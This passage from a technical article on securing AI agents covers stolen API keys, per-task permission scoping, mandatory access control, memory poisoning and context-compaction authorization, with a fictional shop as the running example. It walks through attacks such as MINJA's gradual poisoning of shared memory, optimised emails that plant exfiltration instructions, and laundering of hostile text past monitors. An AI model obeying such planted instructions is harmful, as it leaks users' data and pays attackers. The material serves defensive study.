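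PyPI recommends that projects replace stored publishing tokens with Trusted Publishers, a form of the workload identity federation that OpenAI and Anthropic offer. LiteLLM has adopted them, as has Telnyx, whose package the attackers also poisoned. The malicious LiteLLM versions appeared five days after the poisoned Trivy, so a short-lived token stolen early in that period would have expired by then. Trusted Publishers would not have stopped code in the publishing job from using a fresh token immediately, so PyPI also suggests requiring a person to approve each release.

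Companies that install packages can protect themselves with a lock file, which records the exact version and checksum of every package. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, used package versions fixed in advance and was not affected by the attack. PyPI also suggests waiting before installing new versions, for example by refusing any that are less than three days old. Both malicious versions were gone within three hours, so even a one-day wait would have avoided them.

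A waiting period before installing new releases can also delay security fixes. In March, LiteLLM told affected users to go back to 1.82.6 or earlier, or move to a later verified release. Its clean replacement was 1.83.0. Both 1.82.6 and 1.83.0 contained the database flaw in the key check, which affected every version from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6. LiteLLM had not yet announced that flaw. An operator who installed either version and then stopped updating avoided the malicious code but was exposed to anyone who could reach the gateway and knew of the flaw. PyPI recommends pairing a waiting period with a scanner for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates, skip the waiting period for security fixes by default.

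### Companies that store other companies' keys

An intruder who takes over a gateway gets every key on it at once. The bound on the loss from one stolen key becomes a sum over all the stored keys:

L ≤ Σᵢ min(Cᵢ, rᵢ × pᵢ × Tᵢ)

The letters mean the same as in the bound for one key, and i numbers the keys. If the shop's gateway holds keys for three providers, each with a $700 cap, the shop can lose at most $2,100 a month. Without caps, a thief who spent as fast on each key as METR's attacker did, about $1,200 an hour, would pass that total in 35 minutes.

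The sum is much larger for a vendor that holds keys for many customers. Braintrust sells software for testing and monitoring AI applications, and its customers store their model keys with it. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, a report of suspicious behaviour on 4 May 2026 led Braintrust to discover that an intruder had got into one of its AWS accounts, which probably gave them access to customers' keys. Braintrust locked the account, replaced its own internal secrets and emailed customers the next day, advising all of them to replace any organisation-level provider keys they had stored with it.

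By the time of SecurityWeek's report, Braintrust had confirmed one affected customer, and three others had reported suspicious jumps in their usage. The company had found no wider exposure, but its investigation was still open. Normal usage is weak evidence that a key is safe, since the thieves Wiz followed waited at least four days before using a key heavily. Jaime Blasco, the chief technology officer of Nudge Security, told SecurityWeek that every AI testing, monitoring and gateway tool a company adopts "becomes a credential warehouse". He works for a security vendor, but OpenCode's breach in October supports his point.

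OpenCode's Console service lets a team share access to models without giving each member the provider's key. This protects the key from careless colleagues, as a gateway should, but Console has to store the keys to do it. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenCode Breach Could Affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that an intruder got into an old system that OpenCode was shutting down, and may have taken provider keys from it. OpenCode said the breach affected 1.4% of Console users, all of whom had linked outside providers. The old system evidently still had access to live keys.

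Stored credentials can also let a thief run code directly. NVIDIA's Brev service rents out cloud machines and creates SSH keys to control them. The Tom's Hardware article *NVIDIA Brev security breach may have exposed SSH keys* reports unauthorised activity on the service between 4 and 20 October. Someone with one of these keys might be able to run commands on a customer's machine, depending on what the key allows. NVIDIA replaced the keys and found no evidence of misuse, but it hasn't explained how the intruder got in.

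Customers can't secure a vendor's servers, but they can choose which key to give the vendor. If the shop wants to try a monitoring service, it can create a separate project with a low hard cap and give the vendor a key that can only request answers from one model. After a breach, the shop revokes that key and the assistant keeps running on its own key. If the shop had shared the assistant's key, it would have to either take the assistant offline or leave a stolen key active while it changed the settings everywhere.

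### Standing keys and keys for one task

A malicious ticket can get the model to write and run an attacker's code in the shop's sandbox, without any flaw in a server. Even if a vault keeps the keys out of the sandbox, a hijacked agent can still use its connectors.

Most companies give an agent a standing credential, which is valid all the time and covers every task the agent might ever do. The shop's agent might be able to read orders, track parcels, issue refunds and send email. If a hostile ticket hijacks it during a question about a parcel, it can issue refunds as well. The alternative is to issue a new credential for each task:

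1. A customer's request arrives, and an ordinary program outside the agent decides what kind of task it is.
2. The program looks up the permissions for that kind of task. It gets a token with only those permissions, limited to that customer's records and valid for a few minutes.
3. It starts a new sandbox for the task and either puts the token there or attaches it to requests from outside, as a vault does.
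4. When the agent has finished, the program deletes the sandbox, and the token soon expires.

In the parcel conversation, the agent could then read one customer's orders and call the courier. Any refund request it made would fail, however the ticket was worded. But an attacker who can choose the task can get around some of these restrictions by opening the conversation with a refund request, which makes it a refund task, so the shop still needs to limit the amount and check that the order exists.

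Limiting a key to one task helps more when the attacker can't choose the task. Suppose somebody plants instructions in a product review, and an agent reads the review while writing a weekly summary. If the agent has a standing key, the instructions could make it use any of its tools, whereas a key issued for the summary would only let it read reviews and save one document.

### Predicting what a task needs

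The second step in the list is easy for a shop with four kinds of task, because an engineer can write the table by hand. But a large company's staff give agents thousands of different tasks in ordinary language. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) tested whether a small language model could read each task and predict the permissions it needs.

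Noyan's system adds two steps to a role-based limit. R is the set of permissions that the department's role allows, Q is the set that the small model predicts for the task, and X contains any permissions that fixed rules remove because the combination is dangerous, such as reading a database and sending web requests. The agent gets

E = (R ∩ Q) − X

The data consisted of 600 invented tasks at an imaginary company with six departments. Each task was labelled with the permissions it needs from a list of 15. Noyan trained the model on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. To measure how much a hijacked agent could do, he gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31. The table shows the average number of points left under each arrangement, and how often a task lost a permission it needed.

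| Arrangement | Points left, of 31 | Share removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 15 permissions for every task | 31 | 0% | 0% |
| Limit by department role | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Limit by predicted task needs | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Both limits | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

The role limit removed little because a role has to cover everything a department does. Predicting each task's needs removed about three times as much, and adding the role limit made almost no difference. The percentages count every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. They are also measured against an agent with every permission in the company, which makes the reductions look larger. The prediction step removed 78.3% of the permissions left to an agent already limited by role.

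Of the 4.89 points left under prediction alone, only 0.53 were for permissions the task didn't need. The other 4.36 were for necessary permissions, so even a perfect predictor could have removed no more than about 86%. A hijacked agent would still have those permissions, because removing them would stop the task.

With both limits, 23 of the 100 tasks lacked at least one permission they needed, and each would have failed or waited for a person to approve more access. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should fail on fewer than 10% of tasks and have a precision (the share of granted permissions that were necessary) of at least 0.90. None of the settings he tried met both conditions. The closest used a fixed list of approved cases to decide when to grant permission to email outsiders, which cut the small model's failures from 21% to 18%.

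Noyan also compared his model, which has 355 million parameters and took about 14 minutes to train, with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general model that he gave six worked examples. Haiku left 14% of tasks without a permission they needed, compared with 21% for Noyan's model at its recommended setting, but it granted more unnecessary access, 0.91 points per task compared with 0.53. Using Haiku would therefore mean fewer interruptions but more exposure. Noyan argues that the predictor needn't improve as agents do, because it works from the task and doesn't have to judge the agent's behaviour. That seems right for permissions, as long as tasks don't become longer and vaguer.

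The fixed rules added nothing while the predictor worked, because the predictor never granted a forbidden combination. Noyan then removed the predictor to simulate an attacker getting past it. In three departments, the rules cut risk points by 11.5% to 13.6% but also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks. In the other three, they cut no risk points. The problem was that the rules were checked before the task began, against everything the role allowed. Of the 57 tasks they blocked, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Checking while the task runs, and refusing only when an agent tries to use the second permission, should avoid most of those failures, but Noyan didn't test it.

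All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the study measures how much authority remains, not how often an attack would succeed. The predictor reads the task description, and Noyan acknowledges that it will grant too much if an attacker has influenced that description. In the shop's support chat, the customer writes the description. The shop would do better to derive permissions from its own table of tasks and use the customer's message only to choose a row.

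### Rules outside the agent's control

A list of permissions can't express every limit the shop wants. The agent may need to read orders and send email in the same task, but it shouldn't email one customer's order to another. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose SEAgent, a framework that looks at the sequence of actions. It uses mandatory access control, in which the system enforces rules that the restricted program can't change.

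An administrator first labels each agent, tool and document store with security attributes, such as how sensitive its data is. SEAgent then sits between the agents and their tools and keeps a graph of how information has moved. Before each action, it compares the path in the graph with the administrator's policies, which can allow the action, block it or require the user's approval. Text in a prompt can't change the policies or the labels, so a persuasive ticket may change what the model attempts, but SEAgent still applies the same checks.

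Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action τ ∉ T_q, where T_q is the smallest set of actions needed for the user's request q. This applies least privilege to single actions. But nobody knows T_q in advance, a gap that Noyan tries to fill with a prediction. SEAgent relies on its policies instead, so its protection depends on how well the administrator has described the paths that legitimate work follows.

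One of their examples is a smart home where the owner's agent can open the front door and read messages that guests leave. A guest has no right to open the door, but the agent reads the guest's message with the owner's permissions and may follow an instruction in it to open the door. Ji and colleagues tested this kind of attack on SecAlign, which trains a model to resist planted instructions, and found that it was still practical. They recommend keeping the contexts of different users apart. The same problem, which Hardy described in a compiler in 1988, can occur between agents when one with few permissions sends a message that gets another with more permissions to act.

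Ji and colleagues report that no attack in two test collections, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, succeeded against SEAgent. The attacks covered planted instructions in tool results, poisoned document stores, untrusted agents and confused deputies. SEAgent completed about as many ordinary tasks as an agent without protection and raised few false alarms in most situations. IsolateGPT, an earlier system that isolates each tool and uses a language model to plan the work, completed up to 34% fewer tasks and raised false alarms in up to 20% of the tasks that needed several tools. In tests with several cooperating agents, SEAgent raised the share of goals achieved by up to 10.7% and cut the text the models processed by more than 38%, without noticeable delay.

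A success rate of zero on two sets of known attacks doesn't mean that other attacks would fail. Because SEAgent applies fixed rules, an attacker would have to find a harmful sequence of actions that the policies allow, and the shop's policies might be looser than the researchers'. For example, a malicious request to redirect a customer's parcel could follow the same path as a legitimate one.

A company could use both SEAgent and Noyan's predictor, because they limit different things. The predictor reduces what an agent can access when a task begins, but it caused many interruptions on Noyan's data. SEAgent leaves the tools in place and restricts how the agent combines them, which may explain why it lost so little useful work. But Ji and colleagues assume that the tools come from a trusted source. Malicious code in a tool could read the machine's credentials without the agent requesting any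 action, as the poisoned LiteLLM package did, so SEAgent would have nothing to check.

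## Poisoned agent memory and who may write to it

A note that an agent saves during a task stays in memory after the credential for that task expires. If the shop's assistant has saved the false rule about refunds for customers with code 7, it may fetch that note next month while helping someone else, using a new, valid token. The shop therefore needs to control who can write to the memory, whose conversations it can be used in, and what the assistant may do based on a note.

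Someone with a credential for the memory store can write to it directly, and narrow permissions on the store limit the damage. A customer can also get the agent to save a false record just by asking it questions, which does little harm to other people if each customer has a separate memory. The agent may also save an attacker's text from an email or a product review. Narrow permissions and separate memories don't stop this, because the agent is using its own valid permission to write to the right memory.

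### Writing to the store with a credential

The scopes on the shop's OpenAI key don't cover the agent's memory store, so an administrator has to set permissions in the store's own database. AgentPoison, an attack published in 2024, depends on the attacker being able to write to the agent's memory. The attacker adds records that pair a trigger phrase with an example of harmful behaviour, and when a later question contains the trigger, the agent retrieves those records and imitates them. *Trojan Hippo* (Piet, Das and colleagues, 2026) puts the attack's success rate above 80% with fewer than one poisoned record in a thousand. In a store of 20,000 notes, that would be fewer than 20 poisoned notes. An employee who read 100 notes at random would have about a 90% chance of seeing none of them.

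In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) consider direct access to an agent's memory unrealistic because most attackers can only talk to the agent. Direct access is realistic when a company has lost its credentials, and the poisoned LiteLLM package collected database passwords. The shop could limit what a stolen password gives access to by storing customers' notes separately from its own policies.

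| Program or person | Customers' notes | Shop policies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chat service | Read and add | Read |
| Sandbox | No access | No access |
| Monthly training | No access | No access |
| Staff | Read and delete | Write, after a colleague's review |

A thief with the chat service's credential could then add false notes but couldn't change the refund policy or delete the entries that would help an investigator. The split also helps when there is no thief, because if the assistant saves the claim about code 7, the claim goes into one customer's notes and not the shop's policies. But the model reads notes and policies in the same prompt and might still act on the note, so the refund tool should check the stored policy before it pays.

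### Poisoning a shared memory with ordinary questions

Some agents keep a record of each past question along with the reasoning that answered it. When a new question arrives, the agent fetches the most similar records and uses them as examples. If all users share one memory, any of them can supply the examples that the agent will follow for the others. Dong and colleagues built an attack on this, called MINJA, that needs nothing beyond an ordinary user's access. In the shop, it might work like this:

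1. The attacker asks how to return a coffee machine and adds that the returns address for coffee machines has moved to a unit he rents.
2. The assistant accepts this, reasons that coffee machines now go to the new address, and answers accordingly. The store saves the question and the reasoning.
3. The attacker asks similar questions, each time leaving out a little more of the added claim. The assistant keeps reaching the same answer because it fetches the earlier records as examples.
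4. In the end, the store contains an ordinary question about returning a coffee machine, with reasoning that leads to the attacker's address. When a real customer asks, the assistant fetches that record and imitates it.

The gradual shortening matters because the agent searches for records by similarity, and a question full of odd claims about addresses wouldn't resemble a real customer's question. The shortening also makes the record harder to spot, since the question left in it is harmless.

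The researchers tested MINJA on a medical-records agent, a web-shopping agent and an agent that answers multiple-choice questions. The attacker aimed to swap one patient, medicine, product or answer for another. On average, 98.2% of the attacker's questions produced the false reasoning, and 76.8% of later users' questions then produced it too. The second figure ranged from 57% for swapped patients in one hospital database to 98.9% for swapped products in a simulated web shop with GPT-4o. Performance on unrelated questions fell by less than 2 points on average, except in the multiple-choice test, where it fell by 10.

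The test conditions favoured the attacker. The shopping and multiple-choice agents started with an empty memory, and the medical agent had four records. For each swap, the attacker asked 10 or 15 questions. These were mixed with 30 or 50 questions from other users, none of which concerned the patient or product under attack.

### How much genuine records help

Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a medical agent that already had six genuine records, four about other matters and two about the patient under attack. The table gives the share of attacks that made the agent return another patient's data.

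| Genuine records at the start | Records fetched per question | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3 | 62% | 53% |
| 6 | 3 | 7% | 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 20% | 13% |
| 6 | 10 | 38% | 27% |

Six genuine records nearly stopped the attack when the agent fetched three records at a time. The agent measured similarity by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one question into another, and the genuine questions about the patient were closer to the doctor's question than the attacker's were. Doubling the attacker's questions from two to four made no significant difference, but fetching more records did, as expected in such a small store. With six genuine records and four poisoned ones, an agent that fetches ten reads nearly everything.

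Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would rarely work in a hospital with millions of records. That seems too optimistic, because records about other patients may not protect a patient who has none. In MINJA's tests, where the genuine questions never mentioned the victim, raising the number of those questions from 25 to 100 cut the success rate for swapped patients from 68.9% to 31.1%. But the rate fell only from 95.6% to 88.9% for swapped medicines and from 98.9% to 97.8% in the web shop. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Sunil and colleagues tried one question about one pair of patients, and most of MINJA's tests retrieved records by meaning instead of by edit distance.

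The risk to the shop probably depends on the product. If the agent's memory holds hundreds of genuine records about returning coffee machines, the attacker's records have to compete with them. But the attacker may be the first to ask about a tent the shop started selling yesterday, and then there would be no genuine records to compete with.

### A separate memory for each customer

If each customer's conversations can read only that customer's records, the attacker's claim about coffee machines stays in his own records. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker can get around this by hijacking an account, but he would have to hijack the account of every customer he wanted to deceive, whereas one free account is enough to poison a shared memory. They still recommend separate memories and strong logins.

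Keeping customers' notes separate depends on how the service identifies each customer. The chat service should take the customer's identity from her login and add it to every search, so that the model can't control whose notes it fetches. If the assistant accepts an email address typed into the chat as proof of identity, anyone who knows the address can read that customer's notes and add to them. The assistant shouldn't keep lasting memory for visitors who haven't logged in.

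With separate memories, the agent can no longer use what it learns from one customer to help another. Sunil and colleagues note that hospital staff share the medical agent's memory because one doctor's questions help the next. The shop could recover some of that benefit by having an employee review useful answers and copy them into the policy store, which the assistant can only read.

A customer can still poison her own memory, for example with a claim that the shop promised her free returns for life. This harms only the shop, and a refund tool that checks the order and the policy should catch it. The risk is greater if another agent reads every customer's notes, say to write a weekly report for the staff, because that agent's memory is shared again and a hostile note from one customer can reach it.

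### When the agent saves the attacker's text itself

Suppose a customer asks whether a tent is any good, and the assistant reads the reviews. One of them includes an instruction to remember that this customer wants copies of her order history sent to a certain email address. The assistant saves this in its notes about her and, weeks later, emails her order history to that address. It had permission to read the review, save the note and send the email. Keeping a separate memory for each customer doesn't prevent this, because the note is in the memory of the customer it harms.

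Security researchers have planted lasting instructions this way in ChatGPT and Gemini, and Palo Alto Networks has shown that prompt injection can alter an agent's memory and cause lasting malicious behaviour. Piet and colleagues measured how reliable such an attack can be, using an email assistant they built that reads an inbox, sends messages and remembers past sessions. The attacker sends one email, and the assistant saves its hidden instruction when it reads the inbox. Nothing happens until the user discusses money, health, tax, a legal matter or identity documents, when the assistant emails the user's message to the attacker.

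Today's models ignore many crude instructions, so the researchers used a program to improve the email. It wrote variants, tried them on a copy of the assistant, had another model grade the failures, and kept the best variants. The researchers tested the finished email on 20 new cases for each type of memory. The table shows how often the attack still worked after 100 harmless sessions.

| Type of memory | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5-mini |
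| --- | --- | --- |
| List that the agent edits when asked to remember something | 85% | 15% |
| Facts that a second model extracts from each conversation (Mem0) | 80% | 85% |
| Searchable archive of past conversations | 85% | 80% |
| Past conversations kept in the prompt | 100% | 60% |

Emails written for GPT-5-mini also worked on the larger GPT-5 in 70% of cases with the searchable archive, but in none with Mem0. All these figures are rough, because when the researchers shuffled the order of the harmless sessions for Gemini, the success rate had a standard deviation of 43 percentage points with the archive and 33 with conversations kept in the prompt. They also assumed that the attacker knows the assistant's instructions, tools and type of memory. That is a strong assumption for a small shop's assistant, but a weaker one for a popular product that an attacker can sign up for and study.

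They then tried four defences. The next table gives the results for Gemini with the searchable archive. Without a defence, the assistant completed an average of 99% of ordinary tasks across seven kinds of work.

| Defence | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | What the assistant mainly loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85% | 99% | Nothing |
| Save only the user's own messages | 5% | 89% | Memory of its own replies |
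| Save nothing after reading the inbox | 5% | 71% | Facts learnt from emails |
| Limit each entry to 80 characters | 30% | 89% | Parts of longer notes |
| Send nothing after reading untrusted text | 0% | 71% | Reading an email and answering it in one session |

Two of these are access controls whose permissions depend on what the agent has already read. Once an assistant has opened the inbox, one control stops it from writing to memory for the rest of the session, while the other stops it from sending email. Under the ban on sending, the researchers' software also marks each memory entry saved after the assistant has read untrusted text, and any later session that fetches a marked entry can't send email either. The researchers prove that the attack can't succeed under this rule, but the rule makes an email assistant much less useful because it can't answer the emails it reads.

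The shop could accept the ban on saving because it would lose little. Once the assistant has read a review, it would save no more notes until the conversation ends, so it would not record a shoe size that the customer mentions afterwards.

### Judging a note by its wording

The obvious alternative to restricting who may write to an agent's memory is to have a model inspect each entry and reject suspicious ones. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag questions that suggested one patient's data was stored under another's name. It caught 261 of 270 attack questions in the two medical tests but none of the 225 in the shopping and multiple-choice tests, because the instruction didn't describe the attacks used there. A general request to flag anything risky caught 53 of 135 attack questions in the shopping test and wrongly flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions in one of the medical tests.

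Sunil and colleagues gave each memory entry a trust score from 0 to 1, based on several checks. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the filter rejected all 23 entries it considered, including harmless ones, so the agent remembered nothing. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 entries, each with a score of 1.0, and 54 of those were poisoned. Part of the score came from comparing the agent's answer with a known correct one, which a live shop would not have.

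Other filters compare entries with one another. A-MemGuard looks for a consensus among the reasoning in similar records, and Piet and colleagues report that it cut attack success by over 95%. But *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that a memory made of separate facts has no reasoning to compare. The shop's notes are of this kind. The same paper notes that one earlier attack through tool results needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would have stopped it. That wouldn't stop Trojan Hippo, which needs only one email.

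### Recording where a note came from

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that a defence shouldn't rely on a note's wording, because the agent rewrites it. If the agent summarises the hostile review in its own words, the note looks like any other. Louck calls this laundering and describes two more forms of it. A trusted tool can repeat the attacker's text in its output, and an attacker can plant the same claim in several places so that it seems confirmed.

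In his design, called TMA-NM, a program outside the agent (the monitor) records each entry's origin when the agent saves it: the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted outside source. The monitor determines the origin from the channel through which the text arrived, never from the text itself. Text from users and trusted tools can justify an action, the agent's own notes can only inform an answer, and untrusted text can justify nothing. A note that the agent derives from untrusted text stays untrusted however the agent words it, and a tool's output is also untrusted if untrusted text went into the tool.

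The monitor checks an action such as sending an email or paying money as follows:

1. It takes the value that matters for security, such as the recipient's address, and looks for untrusted entries that supplied it.
2. If there are none, it allows the action.
3. If there are some, it allows the action only if at least two independent trusted sources confirm the value, or if the user has approved this exact action. An approval works once and covers one tool, value and amount.
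4. Otherwise it refuses, and the user can still confirm the action.

In the tent example, the monitor blocks the email because the address came from a review, no trusted source confirms it, and the customer hasn't approved sending anything there. It does so even if the note reads like something she once requested.

The shop would have to adapt the categories, because Louck assumes the user is trusted, and the shop's users are strangers. If the monitor treated everything a customer typed as trusted, a customer's claim about code 7 could justify a refund. The monitor should accept what a customer says about her own delivery address and contact details, but only staff should be able to set policy.

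### What the design proves and costs

Louck states the weakness of other defences formally. A defence D gives each memory entry x a level of trust D(x). It is malleable if an attacker has some way of transforming the entry, written τ, that raises the level without anybody's consent:

D(τ(x)) > D(x)

He then modelled the memory in a formal language and used the program TLC to check every state the model can reach. The model has three memory slots, allows at most two sessions and requires two confirmations. He reports that any rule that decides from the wording, or from links that the wording can break, lets some laundered entry cause an action. If nobody records an entry's origin when it is written, an attack succeeds. With the full design, no attack succeeds in any of the 3,270 reachable states. A further argument extends this last result to larger memories and more sessions, but TLC checked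 only part of that argument and Louck did the rest by hand.

The last result is less surprising than it sounds, because the model allows an action only when the security condition holds. The proof shows that rewriting a note can't get around this rule. Louck assumes, but doesn't prove, that a real system labels its entries correctly. He also assumes that outsiders can't forge a trusted tool's messages or the user's approval.

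Louck tested TMA-NM on eight models with his own benchmark. Laundered entries caused a harmful action in 68% of runs without a defence and in 47% with a defence that tracks links between entries. With TMA-NM, they caused none in 192 runs for each form of laundering, so the true rate for each is probably below 2%. TMA-NM also blocked the attack in 96 runs on Mem0, which rewrites what it stores, because the monitor keeps the labels in its own record. Louck built the versions of the rival defences himself, so somebody else needs to repeat the comparison.

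The check takes about a millionth of a second, compared with about two seconds for asking a model to judge an entry. Its main drawback is that it interrupts users, who have to confirm every action that depends on an outside value unless two trusted sources have confirmed that value. When Louck no longer let trusted sources confirm values, the share of completed tasks fell from 96% to 77%. He hasn't measured how often two such sources exist in ordinary work. A small shop could often have only one, its own order database.

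The design is also vulnerable to corrupt sources, and 67% of attacks succeeded when an attacker controlled two independent trusted sources. Requiring three confirmations stopped these attacks. When the attacker had compromised a single company, counting two sources from that company as one also stopped them. The design doesn't stop a false note from influencing an answer, either. If the coffee-machine customer only asks for the returns address and posts the parcel herself, the assistant takes no action that the monitor could block.

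Finally, the monitor has to identify which entry the agent took a value from. This is easy in Louck's main benchmark, but the source isn't visible in a deployed model. One of his supporting studies inferred the source by matching text, which he concedes an attacker could evade by disguising the value. He suggests attaching a token to each value as it moves through the system but hasn't built that yet.

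### When a summary replaces the user's words

When an ongoing conversation gets too long for the model, the software around the agent has a model summarise the earlier messages, and the agent continues from the summary. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects permissions. It tests the step where a model rewrites text of mixed origin, which is also the weak point in notes read back in later sessions, though the paper doesn't cover those notes.

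The researchers used Progent, a defence that reads the user's request and lists the actions permitted for it, much as Noyan's predictor does. Progent treats the latest user message as the request. But Claude Code and Codex, Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents, insert the summary as a user message, and did so for all 1,108 automatic summaries the researchers recorded. Progent then reads the summary as though the user had written it.

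In one experiment, a user gave an agent her landlord's bank account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which contained a different account number. After the software summarised the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), or 59% of cases when a stronger model wrote the permissions. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed that payment. An agent working from the summary made the wrong payment in 33 of 80 runs.

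Better summaries would only partly help. Recent models flagged the attacker's account in 219 of 220 summaries when it came with an instruction, but they usually left it unmarked when the attacker presented it as plain data. Fei and colleagues prove that there is a limit here. Let p_L be the probability that a system accepts a value from a genuine record, and p_A the probability that it accepts one from a forged record. If the system sees only text, then

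p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

Here P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the texts the system might see when the record is genuine and when it is forged. The total variation distance, TV, measures how much they differ, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap. If the attacker copies the format of genuine notices exactly, TV is 0, and the system must accept forged records as often as genuine ones.

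Louck's design still protects the user after such a summary if the monitor labels the summary correctly. A summary of a conversation that included the notice would be untrusted, so it couldn't justify a payment to the attacker. It also couldn't justify a payment to the landlord, even though the user gave the landlord's account herself, unless the system kept her original message. If the monitor instead treats every message in the user's position as the user's, as Progent does, it trusts the summary and the design no longer protects her. Louck's proof doesn't cover that mistake because it assumes correct labels.

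### Keeping the user's own words

Fei and colleagues let the agent read the summary but give the permission system only the user's messages, word for word. When each message arrives, a program signs it with a secret key and numbers it. Before deriving permissions, the software checks that every signature is valid, that the messages are in order and that none is missing. If any check fails, the agent may take no action until the next request. An attacker can therefore cause a refusal but can't add to the permissions.

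The message count protects against an attack that labels alone would not reveal. Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund her card and then cancels the request. If an attacker deleted the cancellation from the saved conversation, the refund request would still be genuine and correctly labeled, but the missing number would reveal the deletion.

The researchers ran 40 attacked conversations under several arrangements, including one without any summary.

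| Source of the permissions | What the agent read | Attacker's actions completed | User's tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Summary as a user message | 7 | 9 |
| Latest message only | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 18 |
| User's signed messages | Summary as a tool result | 0 | 19 |
| User's signed messages | User's messages only | 1 | 26 |
| Original request | Whole conversation | 2 | 27 |

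With signed messages, the agent finished about as many tasks as it did when the summary was only moved out of the user's position. The checks take less than half a millisecond per request. Only one attack succeeded, in a case where the user's request hadn't specified a recipient. The researchers acknowledge that signatures can't establish the right value when the user leaves it to a document. For example, if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives, the system needs to know who sent the notice. They ran these tests on replayed conversations with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and haven't yet built the method into a product.

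OpenAI has adopted a simpler version in Codex, whose reviewer of risky actions has treated summaries as the assistant's words since 15 October 2026. When the researchers altered a saved session so that the summary contained a false request from the user, the older reviewer approved 5 of 33 harmful actions and the new one approved none. But a filter they built on the same principle accepted old user messages that an attacker had copied into a file the agent could edit.

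Coding agents often keep their memory in such files. Claude Code loads a project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, as a user message at the start of a session, and the agent may be able to change that file. If an attacker gets the agent to write an instruction there, it would appear in the next session as the user's. According to Fei and colleagues, the signatures are unnecessary if the software keeps the user's messages in a store that the agent can't write to. The shop can do this with ordinary database permissions that let the chat service save each customer's messages as they arrive and let the agent's tools only read them.

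## Permissions in a fine-tuning pipeline

A shop can delete a false claim from its assistant's memory, but it can't delete the claim from a model that learned it from the monthly training file. It has to train a new version without the bad examples or go back to an older one. The shop therefore needs to control who can change the training data, and to decide separately when a new model starts answering customers.

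### What each permission allows

OpenAI has separate read and write permissions for files and for fine-tuning. Amazon Bedrock reads training data from S3, Amazon's storage service. A Bedrock training job runs under a service role, an identity the customer sets up for Amazon's software to use. According to AWS's *create_model_customization_job*, whoever starts the job also needs iam:PassRole, the permission to pass such a role to a service.

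| Stage | OpenAI | Amazon Bedrock | What a thief gains from it alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upload the data | Files, Write | Write access to the training bucket | A way to plant false examples |
| Start the job | Fine-tuning, Write | Permission to create the job, and iam:PassRole | Training on files already there, at the shop's expense |
| Read checkpoints | Fine-tuning, Read | Read access to the output bucket | Names of the shop's models at OpenAI, or the job's output files at Bedrock |
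| Share the model | Admin API key | Permission to change other identities' access | A way to open the model to other projects or users |
| Deploy the model | No separate permission | Permission to set up capacity for the model, and bedrock:InvokeModel to call it | Answers from the model, perhaps including customers' details it has memorised |

At OpenAI, each fine-tuning job specifies its training file by ID, so a planted file has no effect until a job uses it. That protection is lost if the shop's script picks the newest file in the project. A Bedrock job reads from a location in S3, so a thief who can write to the bucket may be able to replace a file after an employee approves it but before the job reads it.

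Someone with write access to fine-tuning at OpenAI can create, pause, resume and cancel jobs, according to OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*. They also choose the base model and the learning rate, which determines how strongly each example changes the model. A thief with only this permission can't add examples but could train on an old file that the shop had rejected.

Only organisation owners can share a fine-tuned model with another project. OpenAI's *Checkpoints* specifies that they need an admin key to share a model and to list or withdraw access they have given.

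OpenAI has no separate permission for deploying a fine-tuned model. When training ends, a key that can request answers in that project can call the new model by its ID. Checkpoints can be used as models too. Customers get the new model when somebody changes the model ID in the chat service's settings, which are on the shop's own servers. OpenAI describes its safety test as a check on the model a completed job produces and doesn't mention checkpoints, so the shop should test the exact version it plans to use.

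### One role for most of the pipeline

Model Engineer, one of the custom roles OpenAI suggests as examples of least privilege, can request answers from models, read and write files, and run fine-tuning jobs. A thief with a Model Engineer's key could upload poisoned data, train a model on it and test the result without anyone else's credential. Customers would be safe only as long as the chat service kept calling the old model. If the service switched to the newest model automatically, the thief could use the same key to control the answers customers receive.

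The role is still narrower than OpenAI's built-in member role, and it suits an engineer experimenting with invented data. In the same guide, OpenAI advises customers to separate duties such as reading models, uploading files and managing keys, but it doesn't suggest separating uploads from training.

For SageMaker, its machine-learning platform, AWS recommends a ready-made set of permissions that covers training, evaluation and deployment. Microsoft's Foundry platform separates these permissions more, since its Foundry User role lets users train a model but not deploy it.

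### A split for the support assistant

The shop can make up for the missing deployment permission by using separate OpenAI projects for training and production, with the chat service running in the production project. The chat service can't call a model from the training project until an organisation owner shares it. This works only if the shop trains outside the Default project, because every project can use the models trained there.

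Each month, the process would work like this:

1. An export script uploads the month's tickets to the training project.
2. An employee reads a sample of the file and adds its ID to a list that the export script can't edit.
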